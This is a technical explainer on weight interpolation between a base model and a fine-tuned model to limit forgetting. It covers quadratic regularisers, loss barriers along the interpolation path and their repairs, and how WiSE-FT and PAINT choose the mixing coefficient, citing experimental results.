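Another way to limit movement is to add a penalty to the loss for every weight that leaves its original value. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that this amounts to mixing at every training step. For weight number k, let s_k be its importance to the old task, and let λ set the overall strength of the penalty. The loss is

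L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2)·Σ s_k·(θ_k − θ0_k)²

A training step moves each weight against the gradient of this loss, multiplied by the learning rate η. If g_k is the gradient of the new-task loss, the step is

θ_k ← θ_k − η·g_k − ηλs_k·(θ_k − θ0_k)

With m_k = ηλs_k, this can be rearranged as

θ_k ← (1 − m_k)·θ_k + m_k·θ0_k − η·g_k

The first two terms are the mixing formula with α = 1 − m_k, and the last is the ordinary training update. Each step therefore moves every weight a fraction m_k of the way back to its base value and also adjusts it to fit the new data.

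Applying the rule n times from the base model gives

θ_k = θ0_k − η·Σ (1 − m_k)^(n−1−j)·g_k(j), summed over j = 0 to n − 1

where g_k(j) is the gradient at step j. If m_k = 0.1, the latest gradient counts in full and one from ten steps earlier counts for 35%. Even if the gradient never changed, the weight could move at most ten times as far as a single step would take it. For important weights, m_k is larger and the limit is tighter.

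Mixing once at the end multiplies every gradient's contribution by the same α, regardless of when it came or whether the weight matters to the old task. A penalty, by contrast, acts during training, so if it holds one weight in place, later steps can lower the new-task loss by moving others.

The penalty needs careful tuning. When m_k is between 0 and 1, each step mixes a weight's current value with its old one, but when m_k is above 1, the step overshoots the old value. In a network with 1.2 million weights, Lubana and colleagues found that training became unstable when m_k exceeded 1 for as few as 5 to 31 weights, depending on how they measured importance. They recommend rejecting any combination of η and λ that puts even one m_k outside the range from 0 to 1.

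This rule causes a further problem when importance is uneven. If the most important weight must have m_k below 1, a weight with one hundredth of its importance has m_k below 0.01 and remains almost free to move. Several standard measures of importance are low in the deeper layers, where most forgetting originates. One is Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the outputs. It is the basis of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known penalty method.

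Giving every weight the same importance often worked better. Lubana and colleagues trained a six-layer network on sequences of image-classification tasks, with one pass through the data for each task. On Oxford-Flowers, which they split into 17 tasks, final average accuracy was 37.9% with no penalty, 41.3% with EWC and 59.5% with equal importance. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, the figures were much closer, at 55.3%, 62.5% and 63.9%.

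They also split the update into an ordinary training step followed by explicit mixing with the old weights. The old weight's share in the mix depended on its importance to earlier tasks relative to the current one, so it always stayed between 0 and 1. This raised the EWC result on Oxford-Flowers from 41.3% to 60.0%.

These experiments show that a penalty for moving away from the old weights reduces forgetting in small networks, but they didn't include mixing with the base model after training. The penalty should help there too, because it makes the change δ in the quadratic formula smaller and so reduces the forgetting A. If it is too strong, though, the fine-tuned model won't learn enough of the new task to be worth mixing in. IMM already combines averaging with L2-transfer, Lee and colleagues' name for a penalty that treats all weights as equally important.

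### Pretraining length

The tests of starting points suggest that more training before fine-tuning is safer, but it can also make the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but it was worse after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions.

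The learning rate had been falling during OLMo's pretraining, so those checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data. To remove this complication, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

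A two-layer linear network can illustrate why further pretraining can become harmful. The network learns the features of its data one after another, strongest first. Each additional feature improves the network but is also one more thing that later changes to the weights can damage. In this model, a penalty on moving the weights during fine-tuning delays the point at which further pretraining becomes harmful, but worsens performance on the new task.

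Springer and colleagues study fine-tuning and noise, not mixing, so the consequences for mixing are inferred. If longer pretraining makes the old-task loss rise faster with distance from the original weights, the forgetting A is larger for the same change in weights. In the quadratic model with B = 1, doubling A from 1 to 2 lowers the best α from 0.5 to 0.33 and raises the lowest total loss from 0.5 to 0.67. A long-pretrained model might therefore need a gentler fine-tuning run or a smaller α even if the path has no barrier.

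The effect may not matter for every model. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in fine-tuned performance in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. A model pretrained for longer also starts from a higher level, so it can forget more and still perform better. Most people who fine-tune a model can't choose how long it was pretrained, but where developers publish earlier checkpoints, they can fine-tune two of them, mix each with its original, and compare the results. Flatter pretraining, as in the experiments of Watts and colleagues, may offset some of the added sensitivity.

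### The output layer

The last layer of an ordinary image classifier, often called the head, has one row of weights for each label, so the head of an ImageNet model has 1,000 rows. If the new task is to recognize 45 kinds of scene, people usually replace the head with one that has 45 rows of random weights, which have no counterpart in the base model.

CLIP avoids the problem because it doesn't learn a separate row of weights for each label. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder does the same for a description of each label, such as "a satellite photo of a forest". The score for a label is the dot product of the two lists, each scaled to length one, times a constant. Adding a task only requires new descriptions, so every weight in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Freezing the text encoder during fine-tuning also keeps the descriptions'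 numbers the same at every α, so only the image encoder changes along the path.

Tasks that share their labels need no special treatment either. Neyshabur and colleagues could mix whole networks trained on photographs and drawings because each row of the output layer stood for the same object in both. A language model's output layer has one row for each token in a fixed vocabulary, so it normally poses no difficulty unless fine-tuning adds tokens.

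When the tasks have different labels and the model uses ordinary heads, the simplest solution is to mix only the body (all the earlier layers) and keep a separate head for each task. Lubana and colleagues did this in their experiments. The program that runs the model must then know which task each input belongs to. Knowing the task makes the job easier than with a single head, which must also tell one task's labels from the other's.

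Separate heads don't remove every mismatch. The old head was trained on features from the base model's body and the new head on features from the fine-tuned one, but after mixing, both receive features from the mixed body. If the two original bodies are close, this may do little harm. Otherwise, briefly training the heads with the mixed body frozen could adapt them, though this would require some data from both tasks.

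Training the new head first, with the body frozen, gives the base model a real counterpart to the fine-tuned head. The base model with that head can then be the starting point for full fine-tuning and one end of the path. Filling the base model's missing rows with zeros is worse because the mixed head is then α times the new head, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The predicted labels are the same as with the unscaled new head, but the model is less confident.

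### Recommended settings

According to Crisostomi, mixing a fine-tuned model with its base to recover lost skills is common practice, but has perhaps been studied less systematically than other uses of merging. Much of the support for the settings below therefore comes from work on related problems.

| Choice | Recommended setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Start from the exact base model that will go into the mix | Strong for image models, though many of the tests compare two descendants of one model |
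| Learning rate | Use the lowest rate that learns the new task, with warm-up | Moderate; high rates cause failures in several settings, but the evidence for warm-up comes from tiny networks |
| Duration | Save checkpoints and test mixes of each | Moderate; the direct test has confounding factors, and the other merges several specialists |
| Text encoder in CLIP-like models | Freeze it | Limited; freezing reduced forgetting in one study, which didn't mix the resulting model |
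| Penalty | If forgetting is severe, add an equal pull on all weights and keep every m_k below 1 | Good for reducing forgetting in small networks; its benefit to a later mix is an inference |
| Pretraining length | Try an earlier checkpoint if one is available | Weak; an inference from experiments without mixing |
| Output layer | Use a text-based head or shared labels where possible, and otherwise mix the body and keep separate heads | The need for matching weights follows from the formula; retraining heads after mixing is an untested suggestion |

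## Testing the path and recognising a barrier

Careful fine-tuning makes a usable path likely, but only testing the mixed networks can confirm it. Even when two networks compute exactly the same function, averaging their weights can produce a useless network.

### A barrier with four weights

The function relu(z) returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one hidden unit computes relu(x), another computes relu(−x), and the output is the first minus the second:

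f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

The first unit has an input weight and an output weight of 1, and the second has an input weight and an output weight of −1. The output always equals the input. For x = 3 the units give 3 and 0, so the output is 3, and for x = −3 they give 0 and 3, so the output is −3.

Swapping the units gives a second network, in which the first unit has weights −1 and −1 and the second has weights 1 and 1. Its output is still x. But averaging the two networks sets all four weights to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

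Elsewhere on the path the output is (1−2α)²x, which falls to 0.64x by α = 0.1. If the loss is the squared error at x = 1, it equals 16α²(1−α)². This is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1. Swapping the units back before averaging removes the barrier, because the two lists of weights are then identical.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to swap units, since each unit of the fine-tuned model began as the same unit of the base model. Barriers between the two models usually have other causes, which are hard to see in the weights.

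### Running the test

1. Build mixes at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which makes eleven networks.
2. Check that α = 0 and α = 1 reproduce the known scores of the two models.
3. If the network uses batch normalisation, recompute its stored statistics for every mix.
4. Measure loss and accuracy on held-out examples of both tasks, using the same examples at every α.
5. Plot the four curves against α, and add points wherever a curve bends sharply.

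Steps of 0.1 are usually enough for a first look. Li and Shen (2026) used them in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* to measure accuracy along the path between image models. Kiss and colleagues used 25 points because they were looking for small effects, and *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) used 50 points on each short segment of a longer path.

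Batch normalisation needs its own step because it relies on numbers that training doesn't set by gradient. Each such layer subtracts a unit's average value and divides by its standard deviation, using averages stored during training. Those averages suit one particular network. Mixing them along with the weights goes wrong because a mixed unit's values usually vary less than those of either original. In the first layer, a unit's value before the nonlinearity is linear in its weights. If its values in the two models have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance in the mix is

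σ²·[1 − 2α(1−α)(1−ρ)]

At α = 0.5, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the variance by 5%, and a correlation of zero halves it. *REPAIR* (2022) describes this effect in interpolated networks and names it variance collapse. For batch normalisation, the fix is to run training examples through each mix and store the new statistics. It seems sensible to use examples from both tasks, since their statistics may differ. Most transformers use layer normalisation or a close relative, which calculates its statistics afresh for each input, so there is nothing to recompute.

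Both loss and accuracy matter, because one can improve without the other. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that a lower loss on the path between two text classifiers did not always bring higher accuracy. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), some mixes had a lower loss than both endpoints, but the loss curve still had a bump, where accuracy dropped.

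The usual barrier formula can miss such a bump because it compares the loss along the path only with the losses at the two ends. Suppose the losses at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 1.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0. The barrier is zero, although the loss rises by 0.3 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the "convexity gap", the largest barrier on any stretch of the path, which is 0.3 here. The same eleven measurements are enough to estimate it.

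Small bumps may also be noise. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

### Reading the curves

| Shape | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Old-task loss peaks in the middle, new-task loss falls smoothly | A high learning rate, or a large change in how the network does the old task | Try a small α, mix an earlier checkpoint, or fine-tune more gently |
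| New-task loss rises before it falls, old-task loss is smooth | An output layer that doesn't fit the base model | Train the new head on the base model first |
| Both losses peak in the middle | Mismatched weights, such as the wrong base model or old batch-normalisation statistics, or a very high learning rate | Check the files and statistics, then retrain at a lower rate |
| Old-task loss climbs as new-task loss falls, and no mix is good at both | The new task moved weights to which the old task is sensitive | Look for a solution off the line, using some old-task data |
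| Both losses stay close to their best values over a range of α | Fine-tuning made a change that the old task tolerates | Choose α within that range |

These causes are informed guesses, so it makes sense to rule out the cheap ones before retraining anything.

The last shape is the useful plateau. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) gives an example from a detector trained on one task after another. Some mixes on the line between successive networks had higher accuracy over all the tasks together than either of the two networks.

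A path can also be flat because the two models are almost the same. *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that accuracy stayed stable along the path between object detectors fine-tuned from the same starting point. It treats a low barrier as necessary but not sufficient for useful averaging, since averaging very similar models gains little. If both curves are level from end to end, fine-tuning has probably taught the network very little.

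Accuracy can also peak slightly near one end of the path. Kiss and colleagues found such gains between separately trained networks and call them BUMPs. They tested whether any small change to the weights would have the same effect. In networks 16 times as wide as the standard design, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network raised accuracy by 0.18 points, but moving equally far in a random direction changed it by −0.002 points on average. Moving towards a copy of the other network with about half of the weight differences reversed lowered it by 0.08 points. The gain therefore depends on the direction of the change. It also depends on reordering the other network's units first, since accuracy fell by 0.07 points without that step.

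For those figures, they chose α in advance using the training images. When they picked the best α on the test images, the unordered pairs seemed to gain 0.06 points and the random directions 0.03. A peak of this size on a plotted curve may therefore come only from picking the highest of many points. Even the real gain is just 18 of the 10,000 test images. The gain was larger in damaged networks, about 1.5 points after they removed 95% of the weights, but those networks had already lost about 20 points of accuracy.

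### A joint solution off the line

Even if every mix is a poor compromise, one network may still be able to do both tasks well. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) compared an ordinary fine-tuned model, trained on the new task alone, with a joint model, trained on both tasks together. Both started from the same base model.

They did this for two sequences of five tasks. In one sequence, each task rotated handwritten digits by a further 22.5 degrees. In the other, each task had five classes of small photographs from CIFAR-100. They left the training settings untuned so that forgetting would be severe.

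The old-task loss climbed along the line from the base model to the fine-tuned model but stayed low along the line from the base model to the joint model. The new-task loss stayed low along the line from the fine-tuned model to the joint model. The last two lines, each with low loss on one task, meet at the joint model like the arms of an L.

It was also farther from the base model than the fine-tuned model was. A network with two weights, u and v, can show how this happens. Let the losses be

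L_old = u²

L_new = (u + v − 1)²

The base model is at (0, 0), where the old-task loss is 0 and the new-task loss is 1. Training on the new task alone moves both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the old-task loss is 0.25. The best mix is at α = 0.8, with a total loss of 0.2. Training on both tasks ends at (0, 1), where both losses are zero. That point is a distance of 1 from the base model, compared with 0.71 for the fine-tuned model. Both losses are convex, so no path in this example has a barrier, but no mix comes close to the joint solution.

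In the example, the old-task loss is curved along u and flat along v, and the joint solution lies exactly in the flat direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the digit network. They used the Hessian to estimate the 50 directions in which the old-task loss curves most sharply at the base model, then computed the cosine between each of these and the direction to each new model. With five passes through the data per task, the direction to the fine-tuned model overlapped with these directions. The direction to the joint model was nearly perpendicular to all of them.

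With 20 passes, both directions were nearly perpendicular to the sharp ones, but the fine-tuned model still forgot the old task. Starting in a direction of low curvature is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The curvature grew along the way, so a quadratic approximation at the base model would have predicted too little forgetting. In the language models of Watts and colleagues, the same kind of approximation usually predicted too much. Measurements near the base model can't detect either error, which is a good reason to test the whole path.

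#### What the joint solution depends on

When the joint model started from different random weights than the base model, a barrier separated the two on the photographs but not on the digits.

The tasks also had to have something in common. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing. The more noise they added to the clothing pictures, or the more of the pictures' labels they randomised, the higher the loss rose along the line between the joint and fine-tuned models. In another test, the old-task loss rose along the line to the joint model when they left some digit classes out of the old data used for joint training. A language model has many old skills, and joint training with data for only a few of them could fail in the same way.

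#### MC-SGD

They turned the finding into a training method, Mode Connectivity SGD (MC-SGD), where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. It first trains a fine-tuned model θ1 in the normal way. It then searches for weights θ that have a low-loss path to both models:

minimise over θ: ∫ [ L_old(θ0 + t(θ − θ0)) + L_new(θ1 + t(θ − θ1)) ] dt, for t from 0 to 1

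In the two-weight example, this expression is zero at (0, 1). In practice, MC-SGD replaces the integral with an average over about five points on each line. It also estimates the old-task loss from stored examples, with only one per class per task in these experiments. For the third task and each later one, the most recently found θ replaces θ0.

The table gives results after 20 tasks, with one pass through the data for nearly every task. Each cell gives the average accuracy in percent, then the average drop from a task's best accuracy in percentage points. Each "Shuffled digits" task uses a different fixed scrambling of the pixels. A-GEM and ER-Reservoir also use stored examples. Stable SGD is ordinary training with a falling learning rate and dropout, which switches off random units.

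| Method | Shuffled digits | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 in 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 44.4 / 53 | 46.3 / 52 | 40.4 / 31 |
| EWC | 70.7 / 23 | 48.5 / 48 | 42.7 / 28 |
| A-GEM | 65.7 / 29 | 55.3 / 42 | 50.7 / 19 |
| ER-Reservoir | 72.4 / 16 | 69.2 / 21 | 46.9 / 21 |
| Stable SGD | 80.1 / 9 | 70.8 / 10 | 59.9 / 8 |
| MC-SGD | 85.3 / 6 | 82.3 / 8 | 63.3 / 6 |
| Joint training | 89.5 / 0 | 89.8 / 0 | 68.8 / 0 |

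MC-SGD comes closest to joint training, but much of its advantage over plain training comes from Stable SGD, whose settings it uses to train each θ1. Searching for a connected solution adds 3.4 to 11.5 points over Stable SGD. The search needs old data and a second round of training for each task, so it takes more data and compute than mixing. The networks tested were also small.

Other work supports the idea that a joint solution can be reached from the base model. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, added stored old examples to the training data for each new task. Training first moved toward the ordinary fine-tuned solution, then followed the edge of the old task's low-loss region. Across 100 runs on small ImageNet photographs, the old-task loss on the straight line from the old network to the new one never rose above its values at the endpoints. However, the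 new network ended up near the edge of the region, where the loss on the few stored examples poorly predicted the loss on other old images. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) uses no stored examples and instead keeps the old and new models close enough for the loss to stay low on the straight path between them.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues that researchers should improve the route training takes as well as the loss it minimises. Networks often lose old skills temporarily at the start of new training, even when the loss covers both tasks. This forgetting seems avoidable, because a low-loss path connects the old and joint solutions.

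### Barriers between models that use different cues

Mirzadeh and colleagues explain the old-task loss through curvature. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) instead study what the two networks have learned to look for. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, they trained image classifiers on photographs with a small added box whose position indicated the label. The networks learned to use the box because it was easier to read than the picture. The researchers then fine-tuned them on photographs without boxes and tested models along the line between the base and fine-tuned weights.

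At small and medium learning rates, there was usually no barrier on pictures with boxes, and the fine-tuned model still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned model ignored the box. Reordering the hidden units did not remove the barrier. If the box had predicted the label perfectly during the original training, a barrier appeared at every learning rate. In that case, the base model had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves, so fine-tuning had to build a new way of classifying them.

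Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if the straight path between two models has a barrier, even after allowing for reordered units and similar symmetries, the models must rely on different features of the input. They prove this only for a simplified network. The reverse doesn't hold, because models that use different features can sometimes be connected by a straight path without a barrier.

A smooth path can therefore mean that fine-tuning has not removed the model's reliance on an unwanted cue. In one experiment, 60% of the original training pictures contained a box, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on 2,500 pictures without boxes, using a small learning rate. The fine-tuned model correctly classified 75.8% of pictures without a box, but only 17.5% of pictures with a box in a random position. When the researchers replaced the picture and kept the box, the model still predicted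 the box's label 90.1% of the time.

Their own method adds one loss term to create a barrier between the new model and the base model, and another to make the network's internal features similar with and without the box. Accuracy with a random box rose to 73.4%, and the model followed the box on a replaced picture only 8.8% of the time. Mixing such a model with its base would probably not help, since the path crosses a barrier and leads back to the reliance on the box that fine-tuning removed. More generally, lowering the learning rate may remove a barrier by preventing the change that fine-tuning was meant to make.

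Language models can develop similar differences without any artificial cue. Juneja and colleagues compared copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their training differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Some copies learned to rely on shared words, so they accepted "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat". Others paid more attention to sentence structure. The researchers found barriers between models from different groups but not between models from the same group, even though they measured the loss on ordinary test sentences.

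These pairs are counterexamples to Yang and colleagues' general claim that models fine-tuned from one base share its basin. They also suggest that two runs with the same settings can have different paths to the base, so it may be worth testing a second run before giving up on mixing. However, Juneja and colleagues compared only fine-tuned models, so the pairs don't show a barrier between BERT and either group.

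### Repairs and when they help

The simplest repair is to reorder the hidden units of one network to match the other. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) does this one layer at a time, finding the order that makes the two networks' weights most similar while holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds and needs no data. In the four-weight example, it would swap the units back.

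The method removed barriers between some separately trained image classifiers, but Kiss and colleagues note that these networks were 16 to 32 times wider than normal and used layer normalisation. In more ordinary networks, the activations of the mixed model still vary too little after reordering, a problem called variance collapse. *REPAIR* rescales the mixed model's units to restore their variance, which reduced the barrier between two standard ResNet-18 classifiers from 16% to 1.5%.

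Transformers have more ways to change their weights without changing their output. For instance, each attention head multiplies "query" numbers by "key" numbers, so multiplying all the query weights by 10 and dividing all the key weights by 10 leaves their product unchanged. But averaging this version with the original multiplies the queries by 5.5 and the keys by 0.55, which makes the product about three times too large, and reordering units can't fix that.

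*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows rotations of the network's internal coordinates and other changes that preserve the output. The method starts from matched weights, then trains the rotation and orderings to lower the loss of the mixed network. Li and Shen extend the approach to larger models and transform both networks instead of one. This table gives the loss barriers for pairs of separately trained networks.

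| Pair of models | Plain mixing | Matching weights | Best trained matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet (Li and Shen) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language models, 1 billion weights (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

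Matching weights alone did not lower the barrier for the larger models. Even trained matching left a barrier of 0.23 for Pythia, which makes perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about 26% higher than the geometric mean of the two endpoints. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

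Another option is to go round the barrier on a curve. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) describes the standard method, which fixes the two ends and trains the curve between them to have the lowest average loss. Lubana and colleagues used a quadratic curve with one trainable set of weights, θ_mid:

(1−t)²·θ0 + 2t(1−t)·θ_mid + t²·θ1

It connected networks that relied on the box with networks that didn't, although no straight path between them worked. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found winding paths between separately trained image generators, and between models that match pictures with text. Their algorithm moves a few layers of one network towards the other, restores the variance of the weights, trains until the loss is low again, and repeats.

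These curves show that the low-loss regions are connected, but they have little practical use for keeping old skills. Finding a curve takes training, and one trained on a single task's loss may not have low loss on the other task. Training it on both tasks would require data for both, which could be used to train a joint model directly.

Reordering units and accounting for the wider symmetries matter much less when θ1 started from θ0, because the two networks' units and coordinates already correspond. If a barrier still appears, reordering may not help, as the experiments with boxes showed. It is better to try recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics, using an earlier checkpoint or fine-tuning more gently first.

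Alignment matters again when a base model's developer releases a new version trained from scratch. The fine-tuned model and the new base then share no starting point, so mixing them directly is likely to fail. For this case, *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders units so that the change learned in fine-tuning can carry over from the old release to the new one.

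## Choosing the mixing coefficient

Even on a path without a barrier, the quality of the mix depends on α. Two studies of CLIP set the usual practice. WiSE-FT (2021) defaults to α = 0.5, and PAINT (2022) chooses α by testing mixes on held-out data from both tasks.

### WiSE-FT

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a large CLIP image classifier, ViT-L/14, on ImageNet and mixed its weights with those of the base model. Then they measured accuracy on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it.

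| Test set | Base model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) | Mix at α = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 (a re-creation of the ImageNet test set) | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an older network got wrong) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
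| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.8 points on the average of the shifted sets. The halfway mix beat both networks on all six tests, including ImageNet, for which fine-tuning had optimised. On each of six other classification datasets, the halfway mix also beat the model fine-tuned on that dataset, by 0.7 to 2.8 points. This is consistent with the result of Hao and colleagues for linear regression, where mixing removes some of the noise that fine-tuning has fitted.

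Mixing also made the choice of fine-tuning settings less risky. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, for ten passes through ImageNet at learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. The two runs' ImageNet accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but their accuracies on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points, so ImageNet accuracy alone could not show which run was better. When they swept α for the run at the higher rate, the mixes were at least as good as any model they got by changing the training settings.

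### Why a mix can beat both networks

Suppose two networks classify a sketch of a lemon and a photograph of one, and the only rival label is "tennis ball". These scores are invented:

| Picture | Base: lemon / ball | Fine-tuned: lemon / ball | Average: lemon / ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 6 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
| Photograph | 4 / 5 | 7 / 3 | 5.5 / 4 |

Each network gets one picture wrong, but the average gets both right. This happens because the networks make different mistakes, and each has a wide gap between its top two scores when it is right and a narrow gap when it is wrong, so the network that is right has more influence on the average.

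Wortsman and colleagues found both conditions in their data. They studied networks where fine-tuning had changed only the last layer, because mixing the weights of such networks is exactly the same as averaging their outputs. The base and fine-tuned models often disagreed in cases where one of them was right. The gap between the top two scores was wider for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and wider for the base model on shifted images. When the two disagreed, the halfway mix usually gave the same answer as the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the base model on the shifted sets, except on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

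For networks in which every layer had changed, "Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" gives experimental results but no derivation. On ImageNet and the five shifted test sets, accuracy as α varied never fell below the straight line between the accuracies of the original and fine-tuned networks. The paper leaves open the exact shape of the loss landscape, how errors on ImageNet relate to errors on shifted images, and how to find the best α for a particular use. Its experiments cover only image classification.

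### When 0.5 is a poor default

Using the best α instead of 0.5 raised the average of ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift by at most 0.4 points. This held for two sizes of CLIP, with either the last layer or every layer fine-tuned. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recommend α = 0.5 to anyone without particular knowledge of the task.

The choice of α matters more on some test sets than it does on average. For the smaller CLIP model, accuracy on ImageNet-A peaked at 54.6% with α = 0.25 to 0.30 and fell to 52.2% by 0.5. On ImageNetV2 the best α was 0.70. The paper's "optimal α" scores use a separate α for each test. With ViT-L/14, the 87.1% listed for ImageNet comes from α between 0.60 and 0.70 and the 77.4% listed for the shifted sets comes from 0.35, so no single network in the sweep reached both.

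Setting α = 0.5 lowered accuracy more for other models. ALIGN, a network similar to CLIP but trained on different data, scored 88.2% on ImageNet after fine-tuning and 86.3% at α = 0.5. A large vision transformer that had not learned from image-text pairs fell from 85.4% to 82.9% at the same setting. At α = 0.8, it stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and was 2.2 points better on the shifted sets. On YTBB-Robust, a test made from video frames, the base model scored 95.8%, a model with a fine-tuned last layer scored 66.5%, and the halfway mix scored 89.7%, more than six points below the best mix's 96.0%.

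The best α also depends on the amount of training data. In experiments on seven datasets, again with only the last layer fine-tuned, a small α worked best with one training example per label, and larger values worked better as the data grew. A model fine-tuned on very few examples has probably fitted more of their noise, so the mix should include less of it.

The best α also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a different way of fine-tuning CLIP, for which a mid-range α was not close to the best. The paper suggests that this method moves the weights out of the basin that the base model shares with most ordinary fine-tuned models. That explanation is a conjecture, but it is a reason to be wary of applying the 0.5 rule to an unusual training method.

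Results from 2026 differ. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, mixing greatly raised one bird classifier's held-out accuracy. With a second bird classifier, mixing at α = 0.5 raised accuracy on held-out birds from 76.0% to 82.0%, while accuracy on the birds it had trained on went from 91.2% to 91.5%.

In speech recognition, however, *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) reports that the unmixed fine-tuned model did best on its main held-out test, and that the word error rate rose steadily as the mix moved towards the base model. The sweep covered α from 0.3 to 0.7, so it didn't test mixes closer to the fine-tuned model, such as 0.8 or 0.9, which should lose least on the new task. An earlier mix in the same project had mistakenly averaged two fine-tuned models instead of a fine-tuned model and the base model.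 On another test its error rate was 8.71%, slightly worse than the mean of the two models' rates (7.95% and 9.18%). Checking that α = 0 reproduces the base model's scores would catch this mistake.

### PAINT

Ilharco and colleagues used the same mixing formula for new tasks that differ in kind from the old one. PAINT has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the new task.
2. Mix the two networks, using the α with the highest average accuracy on held-out validation sets from the new task and from a stand-in for the old one.

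The stand-in was usually ImageNet. For new tasks, they chose nine datasets on which a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features beat CLIP itself by more than 10 points. The datasets cover car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, distances on the road and two kinds of overhead image. They fine-tuned for only 2,000 steps of 128 images each.

With ViT-L/14, accuracy on the new tasks rose by 15 to 60 points, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. The gains were this large partly because the base model had a lot of room to improve on all the chosen datasets.

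Their "distance to optimal" is the average accuracy lost by using one network instead of two specialists. For traffic signs with ViT-L/14, the best ImageNet accuracy anywhere on the path is 75.6% and the best traffic-sign accuracy is 99.3%, an average of 87.45%. The best single mix averages 87.0%, so the distance is about 0.45 points. With the much smaller ViT-B/32, the two specialists average 81.0% and the best mix averages 78.4%, a distance of 2.6 points.

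#### Model size and architecture

The pattern holds across the nine tasks. This table shows the published sweeps averaged over all of them, with the single α that gives each model the best overall average.

| CLIP model | ImageNet, base (%) | ImageNet, fine-tuned (%) | Best α | ImageNet, mix (%) | New tasks, mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 48.7 | 0.55 | 60.5 | 87.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 58.7 | 0.60 | 66.3 | 90.5 |
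| ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 72.7 | 0.65 | 74.9 | 92.7 |

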